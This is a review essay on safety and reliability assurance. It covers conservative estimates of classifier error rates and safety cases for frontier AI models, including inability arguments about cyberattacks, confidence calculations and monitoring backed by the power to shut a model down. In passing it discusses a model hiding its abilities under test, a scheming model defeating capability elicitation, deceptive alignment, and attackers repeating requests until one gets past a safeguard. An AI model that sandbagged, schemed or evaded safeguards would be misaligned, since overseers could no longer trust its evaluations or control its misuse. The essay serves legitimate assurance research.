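| Artificial points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated misclassification probability by more than two thirds. A developer who looked only at test error would choose the network trained without it. The right choice depends on whether the small random changes the researchers made to the images resemble the variation a camera would encounter in use.

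The artificial data raise a more serious problem. If the test data represent real use, their error rate directly estimates the misclassification probability, yet the method's estimate is almost four times lower in the main example. Dong and colleagues attribute the low figures to the network's robustness, but the majority vote could also produce them, because a network that is consistently wrong throughout an unlabelled cell gets a perfect score there. The gap is nearly tenfold with sparse data and about 1.5-fold with dense data, as one would expect if missing labels were part of the cause.

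The published upper bounds also look too low. For the main example, the bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The calculation seems to have used the variance where the formula requires its square root. If the published variance is correct, the bound should be about 0.88%.

On the underwater vehicle, adversarial training reduced the estimated misclassification probability, but average precision, a standard score for object detection, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. The researchers also tested a real ground vehicle that recognised five traffic signs. Its average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. They warned that adversarial training might have made this network less reliable overall. They reported no safety target for either vehicle, so we can't tell whether either network was good enough. Both networks are now dated, and their error rates are no guide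 to those of current networks.

### The assumptions and the work they call for

Dong and colleagues state their assumptions openly, and most of them suggest something to do:

| Assumption | Work it calls for |
|---|---|
| The collected data represent real use | Log missions and reweight the data |
| Everything in a cell has one true label | Recheck the cell size as new labelled data arrive |
| The network's majority answer is right where there are no labels | Have people label samples from those cells |
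| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Measure how lighting and camera noise vary |
| Errors in the estimates are independent | Look for causes that affect many cells at once |
| For photographs, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only some regions | Repeat the analysis with other ways of estimating frequency and error |

Researchers have since worked on several of these. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates why the first matters with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will report 86%. Accuracy on Germany's actual mix of cats and dogs is 90.7%. For automatic trains, Wiesbrock models how often different kinds of weather, track and signal occur together, so that customers can inspect the assumed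 profile and engineers can reweight old test results to match it. Language models have the same problem, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that a public dataset is only a proxy for real use. Where usage logs are short, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a range of profiles instead of a single assumed one.

Wiesbrock recommends subdividing cells until the network is about equally likely to fail on any input within a cell, but admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources.

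Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, dropped the assumption that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. They instead learned an unfavourable distribution from the data, which gave lower robustness estimates on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections than the usual assumptions do. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, similarly warn that approximate methods can miss failures and overstate robustness, and propose statistical tests with guarantees.

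True labels are still hard to obtain. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers could label a driverless car's decisions afterwards by checking what happened next. But if a safety monitor made the car brake, engineers cannot observe what would have happened otherwise and have to simulate it. Salako and Muhammad's reliability calculation still treats the resulting labels as correct.

Research on targets has also progressed. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives a network's performance requirements from the safety requirements of the whole system, under stated assumptions about its inputs. Such a derivation still has to start from an acceptable level of risk, which the underwater study lacked.

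### Does the list guide verification?

A team can't decide which assumption to work on first until somebody calculates how much each could change the result. Suppose that 2% of the objects in the four-cell example appear in conditions for which the team has no labels. The majority vote might count almost no errors there. A conservative assessor would count every one of those objects as an error, as Dong and colleagues do when labels conflict, and the bound would rise from 1.49% to about 3.5%. If people then labelled 299 randomly chosen images from those conditions, and the network had classified them all correctly, its error rate there would be at most 1% at 95% classical confidence. Those conditions would then add only 0.02 percentage points to the bound.

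This is good support for the 2020 argument that a disappointing assessment can steer testing, but only if missing labels are treated conservatively. The published method does the opposite, so a team using it could get a reassuring figure and never learn that a day of labelling was the most useful thing they could do.

For very strict claims, the calculation mainly shows that demonstrating them is impractical. Wiesbrock mentions a system that detects 99.9999% of people on railway tracks. By one of his formulas, demonstrating that detection rate would take about 32 million labelled tests if the true miss rate were half the maximum allowed and the risk of each kind of wrong decision were 5%. Simulation could supply that many, but the team would then need evidence that the simulated people and weather resemble real ones. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023),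 on freight trains, also rejects plain random sampling because it takes too many tests to estimate very small error probabilities.

For modest claims, an assessor may not need cells. About 3,000 labelled images, drawn at random from real missions and all classified correctly, would support a claim that the error rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% classical confidence. This requires representative images and correct labels, but no assumptions about cell size or unlabelled regions. Direct sampling therefore seems to be an equally rigorous method with weaker assumptions than Dong and colleagues' own, although they doubt that such a method exists.

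Cells are more useful for deciding what to test or change, and for reweighting results when a vehicle moves to a new site, as with the car in the wet and dry cities.

*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to build testing around this idea. It cites evidence that about a third of the bugs in some conventional software would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear, so finding them would barely improve reliability. The plan is to search for errors where inputs are both common and likely to cause failure, retrain the network on those errors, and reassess it, repeating these steps until it reaches the required reliability. The paper reports no results. Choosing tests that are likely to fail exaggerates the error rate, so the reassessment needs separate representative tests or careful reweighting.

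Choosing tests by their effect on an average can also leave a dangerous cell almost untested. In the four-cell example, the network misclassified six of the 20 objects in murky water at night, but the calculation allocates the extra tests to other cells. Wiesbrock describes a system that could meet its overall target for detecting people on the tracks while missing people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin. If the claim has to hold for every group or condition, the assessor must calculate a separate bound for each, and rare groups or conditions may then need the most tests.

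## A language model and the claim that it cannot help attackers

People who want to misuse a language model adapt to its weaknesses, whereas the conditions an underwater vehicle meets do not depend on how well its classifier did in testing. They can try thousands of requests, keep the one that works and share it with others. Developers who want to show that a model will not contribute to cyberattacks have therefore had to argue from something other than the failure rates used for reactors and cars, mostly the model's lack of ability.

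### The inability argument

In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model is safe to release because, even without safeguards, it could not meaningfully help with a particular harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a version in which the developer sets red lines for dangerous capabilities and provides evidence that the model does not cross them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) develops a fuller version for cyberattacks. It focuses on inability because that is the simplest and best understood reason to expect that a model will not do something. A developer could instead argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm (a control argument), or that a capable model would reliably behave well (a trustworthiness argument).

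The template starts with the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer focuses on the easiest scenarios, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

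The developer then chooses tasks to represent each scenario, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. Evaluators can run the model on these tasks automatically, with a person overseeing it, or in an experiment that measures how much it helps people. The results should show that the model would not enable the non-expert to perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

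A low score on these tasks supports only a narrow claim about the tests. To support the top claim, the developer also needs evidence that the list of scenarios is complete, that the tasks represent real attacks and that the evaluators followed good practice.

Novel attacks are harder to address because nobody can list them in advance or test for them. Goemans and colleagues rely instead on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an effective response if a serious new risk appears. This part of the case depends on what the developer would do if the model turned out to be dangerous, so it is no longer really about inability.

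Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on risk. They thought connecting test results to such a limit would suggest a rigour nobody could yet achieve. But they expected an explicit argument to reveal specific disagreements about safety, which is close to the first benefit that Zhao and colleagues claimed in 2020 for conservative assessment.

### Trying to put a number on the argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to this template to find out whether they could give a probability that its claims were true. They expanded the part about novel attacks into a hypothetical argument that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that no such attack would do more than a billion dollars of damage in that time. The second claim rests on the assumption that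 future attacks using AI will resemble past attacks, none of which did that much damage in the week after its detection.

The seven-day claim has three parts: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and they take the model offline within one day of finding that the safety claim is false. A side claim is that these steps follow one another without delay.

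Writing this out exposed two specific doubts. Attackers try to avoid detection, and some past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks. Executives might also resist shutting down the model if the company stood to lose money. A successful rehearsal shows that staff know how to switch the model off, but it is little evidence that anyone would order them to do it.

Barrett and colleagues used a variant of the Delphi method to estimate how likely such doubts were to be justified. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues didn't have access to human experts or time to consult them, so they used 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model now long out of date. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist, and ran up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation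 of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers stayed steady.

They first tried the method on 100 questions with known answers from Metaculus, a forecasting website. On these questions the panel's probabilities matched the actual outcomes better than the website's forecasts did. They then asked it about eight doubts that Goemans and colleagues had listed:

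| Doubt about the inability argument | Estimated probability that it is justified |
|---|---|
| Cyber risks may grow faster than monitoring can follow | 71% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Serious attacks may remain undisclosed | 69% |
| Evaluators may choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Combined scores may miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers may not see how others enhance the model | 62% |
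| Attackers' own datasets may undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| A scheming model may defeat fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities | 19% |

Repeating the process ten times gave similar answers, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy because every panellist is a copy of the same model. Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%, so the panel hardly distinguished between those doubts. Unlike the Metaculus questions, which had definite outcomes and dates, the claim that "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" is one that nobody could say exactly how to settle.

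Taken literally, the estimates would seriously weaken the safety case. If one doubt has a 73% chance of being justified, the chance that all eight are unfounded is at most 27%, however the doubts are related. Barrett and colleagues did not draw this conclusion about any real model. They expected developers to resolve or reduce most of the doubts with further work on the safety case.

### How doubts add up

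For the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues used invented confidence figures to show how the calculation works. For each part of the claim, the assessor estimates the probability that it is true given the evidence, then multiplies that probability by their confidence in a side claim, such as the claim that a rehearsal represents real conditions.

| Part of the claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its side claim | Product |
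|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Staff take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Multiplying the three products gives about 22%. The assessor is also only 80% confident that the steps would follow without delay, which reduces the result to 17%.

A more cautious method, the sum of doubts, adds the doubts instead. It gives a lower bound on confidence that holds however the claims depend on one another. Here the doubts in the three products are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to more than 100%, so the method guarantees no confidence.

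To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim by either method, the assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the calculation's seven inputs. For a safety case with 100 such inputs, the assessor would need about 99.95% confidence in each. It is hard to imagine what evidence could justify that much confidence in how executives will behave during a crisis.

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both methods but no longer recommend either for general use (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). The methods give very low results for large arguments and almost entirely ignore why an argument has several parts. Two parts might be successive steps that must both work, or they might be different reasons for believing the same thing, in which case adding a part should increase confidence.

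They illustrate the difference with three sub-claims in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and they may depend on one another in any way | Subtract the doubts of 10%, 15% and 20% from 100% | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 90% × 85% × 80% | 61.2% |
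| Each builds on the ones before it | 90% × 89% × 95%, where the last two figures assume that the earlier sub-claims hold | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate and equal share of the risk | Average of the three | 85% |
| Each independently removes doubts about the whole claim | Multiply the doubts, then subtract the result from 100% | 99.7% |

The assessor's doubt about the main claim could therefore range from 0.3% to 45%, depending on how the sub-claims are related. Someone who wanted a favourable answer could get one by treating successive steps as if they were independent reasons. An assessor has to justify the choice of calculation as carefully as the figures used in it.

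Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplication is exactly right for the seven-day claim, because all three steps have to succeed and the estimates for the later steps already assume that the earlier ones have worked. They get the same 22% before allowing for the side claim about delay. With these inputs, the figure is low because the argument is weak, not because the method is overly cautious.

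Barrett and colleagues also used the calculation to decide which doubt to investigate first. They supposed that resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence in that evidence from 60% to 85%, and so raise the final result from 17% to 25%. Resolving the doubt about shutdown would take more effort and raise the final result only to 20%, so they would start with detection.

By the same figures, resolving both doubts would give only 28%. Even perfect evidence for all three steps would give just 40%, because the four side claims would still be uncertain. A team that wanted to rely on the seven-day limit would have to strengthen those claims too, for instance by holding unannounced drills or giving an independent body the power to order a shutdown.

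Barrett and colleagues concluded that they could not justify an absolute level of confidence, but that the process of estimating it could improve a safety case. The example makes the reasoning clearer and identifies specific gaps. But it provides no evidence that the exercise changes what developers do, because the inputs were hypothetical and nobody was deciding whether to release a model.

The team may be unable to close one of the gaps by calculation. If monitoring might miss a novel attack, Assurance 2.0 requires the team to assess the resulting risk before accepting it. But the team cannot estimate the likelihood or severity of an attack that nobody has thought of. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society can withstand an attack that monitoring misses.

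### The case against quantified confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve earlier methods in a report for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They slightly altered the examples that the methods' proponents had published, looked for implausible results, and found them for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the exercise.

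In one case they considered a system with 21 hazards. With good evidence about every hazard, the method gave the safety claim a score of 0.80 out of 1. When they replaced the evidence about one hazard with results that counted strongly against safety, the score fell only to 0.77. They then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, and the score dropped to 0.08, even though the system and the evidence had not changed.

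A developer could have the same problem with an inability argument. If a model failed to help with 19 kinds of attack but was very useful for a twentieth, a method like this would make the developer's case look strong, even though attackers would use the model for the twentieth.

In another example, the method calculated 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, assuming 85% confidence that engineers had identified all its hazards. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, the method still gave 86.4% confidence in safety.

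Graydon and Holloway's broader objection was that the proponents had not shown that their methods worked. Most had offered only an example with a plausible answer. The best empirical support they found was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They argued that a precise figure could lead people to trust a judgement more than it deserved, and that nobody should rely on these methods to approve a critical system without much stronger evidence. Many practitioners seem to agree. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively.

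Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because they calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound and dealing with the reasons it might fail. Strong evidence that one hazard was uncontrolled would stop the assessment before anybody calculated a score. They also multiply the score by their confidence that the list of hazards is complete. In the second example, 90% confidence that engineers have controlled the listed hazards and 0.1% confidence in the list would give a much more sensible 0.09% confidence in safety.

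This answers the counterexamples well, but the initial check depends on judgement. The Nimrod team identified the fire hazard but rated it "Tolerable", and a similar mistake would let a bad argument through to the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby also support their method with worked examples, which are not the kind of evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for.

Graydon and Holloway suggested three tests for any such method. Different assessors should get similar results from the same argument, unimportant differences in how people set out an argument should have little effect, and systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents. The panel of language models produced similar results each time. But Graydon and Holloway pointed out that a method that always reported medium confidence would be just as repeatable, and seven estimates of around two thirds are uncomfortably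 close to that.

The two sides disagree less about how to use the numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby treat them as a supplement to checking the logic and looking for objections, and recommend them mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort would help. For that purpose, a team can vary the inputs and see whether its priorities change. The team cannot decide whether to release a model this way, because that decision requires some view of whether the actual risk is acceptable.

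### Why reliability statistics do not carry over

Neither Goemans and colleagues nor Barrett and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference (CBI). CBI calculations for reactors and cars rely on test results that represent real use. This requires a reasonably stable operational profile, which attackers do not provide.

Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 randomly chosen requests for help with cyberattacks, and its safeguards block them all. If future requests came from the same mixture, the developer would have 95% classical confidence that no more than one in a thousand would get through. Even if the true rate is one in 100,000, an attacker who automatically generates 300,000 varied requests has about a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse that request and succeed nearly every time.

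The safeguards' failure rate depends on how hard attackers try and what they have already learned. A long record without known misuse might mean that the safeguards are strong, or only that no skilled attacker has tried yet. Counting ordinary conversations would be even less informative, because even millions of requests for recipes and spreadsheets would not test the safeguards against someone trying to get around them.

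An inability claim raises a different statistical problem because it concerns the most that anyone could get the model to do, while tests show only what the evaluators got it to do. A model may fail a task because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or too few tools. Attackers might supply better tools or train the model further on their own data. Repeating the same test many times would provide very little evidence about either possibility.

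The model might also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. This resembles the problem of protection software whose tests all have the same outcome. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability, thinks there is a 9% chance that it has the ability and would reveal it under test, and leaves a 1% chance that it has the ability and would hide it. However many tests the model fails, the assessor's confidence that it lacks the ability cannot rise above

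0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 98.9%

To get beyond that, the assessor needs evidence about whether the model is hiding its abilities. For example, evaluators could train the model to do its best on related tasks and see whether its scores rise sharply. The last doubt on the panel's list is that a scheming model might defeat this check too.

The simplest form of CBI does carry over, because it uses no test results. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that releasing a model adds no more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, and believes that if this is wrong it adds no more than one in ten. The worst-case expected increase is

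0.95 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 10⁻¹ ≈ 0.005

or one in 200. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same kind of calculation for taking account of the possibility that a safety case is wrong. These inputs are invented, and it would be very hard to defend the one in ten. But as with the newly certified aircraft, almost all of the bound comes from the doubt, so the developer would do best to reduce that doubt or to limit the damage if the inability claim is false.

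Monitoring and the power to withdraw the model could limit that damage, which would make them a backup claim like those Strigini recommends for aircraft. But Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. An open-source release therefore needs a stronger case from the start.

### When a developer cannot show inability

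If the evidence does not support the claim that a model cannot help attackers, the model may be dangerous or the tests may be inadequate. The developer can add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release without first finding out which is true. Anthropic has added safeguards and restricted access.

Anthropic classifies models and the protections they need by AI Safety Level (ASL). According to Barrett and colleagues, at the end of 2024 it placed current models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet provide useful help beyond what a search engine could. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that it did. The concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks.

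In this case, a gap in the evidence led to a change in protection, as Zhao and colleagues hoped, although it did not require a CBI calculation. Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards.

Each of these responses replaces the inability claim with another claim, which needs evidence of its own:

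| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model cannot give meaningful help | Tests that bring out its full ability |
| Only trustworthy people can use it | Checks on users, secure accounts and protection against theft of the model |
| Safeguards will prevent serious misuse | Determined attempts by skilled people to get around them, and evidence that staff would detect and stop misuse quickly |

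The more a model can do, the more harm an attacker could cause by getting past its safeguards, so capability tests can show how much depends on the safeguards but not whether they work. A developer may explain that it added safeguards because it could not rule out danger, but it still has to show that they are good enough.

A simple calculation can help a developer design safeguards, even without a stable failure rate. Suppose a filter misses one in every thousand harmful requests. An attacker who can make 1,000 varied attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes an account after five blocked requests, each account gives the attacker about a 0.5% chance, and the attacker would need nearly 140 accounts for an even chance of success. The developer might then gain more from making new accounts harder to open than from improving the filter slightly. These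 figures are optimistic because a skilled attacker would learn from each refusal. The developer would need people to attack the whole system to find out how optimistic they are.

### Starting the safety case earlier

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case during development and maintain it until they retire the system. Much of the work on frontier AI instead focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release. They contrast this with aerospace, where engineers make a system safe through decisions throughout its development, and testing is only part of the evidence.

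They also criticise the template's treatment of novel attacks because it gives no argument linking the claim to the evidence. Barrett and colleagues' work supports this criticism, since they could show exactly where slow detection or a reluctant executive would break the argument only after they had written out the missing steps.

A disappointing result is more useful when it comes early enough to change the design. EDF and AREVA could add a hardware backup because the reactor at Hinkley Point had not yet been built. An AI developer who discovers a dangerous ability after training can still restrict access or add safeguards, but changing what the model learned would be much more expensive. Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider measures such as removing hazardous information from the training data, and to record why they accept any remaining risk. Otherwise, they warn, a safety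 case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

The criticism is partly about scope. Goemans and colleagues deliberately wrote their template for release decisions, and expected that developers of more capable systems would need safety cases for other decisions, such as whether to start or continue training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some work on frontier safety cases discusses development, though in little detail.

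The paper's example covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, it outlines where evidence from development, release and later monitoring would go. It does not assess a particular model, so it cannot show whether starting earlier would produce claims that the evidence supports. A developer could test this by deciding before training which capability results would lead it to filter the data, restrict the release or stop, and then publishing what it did when the results came in.
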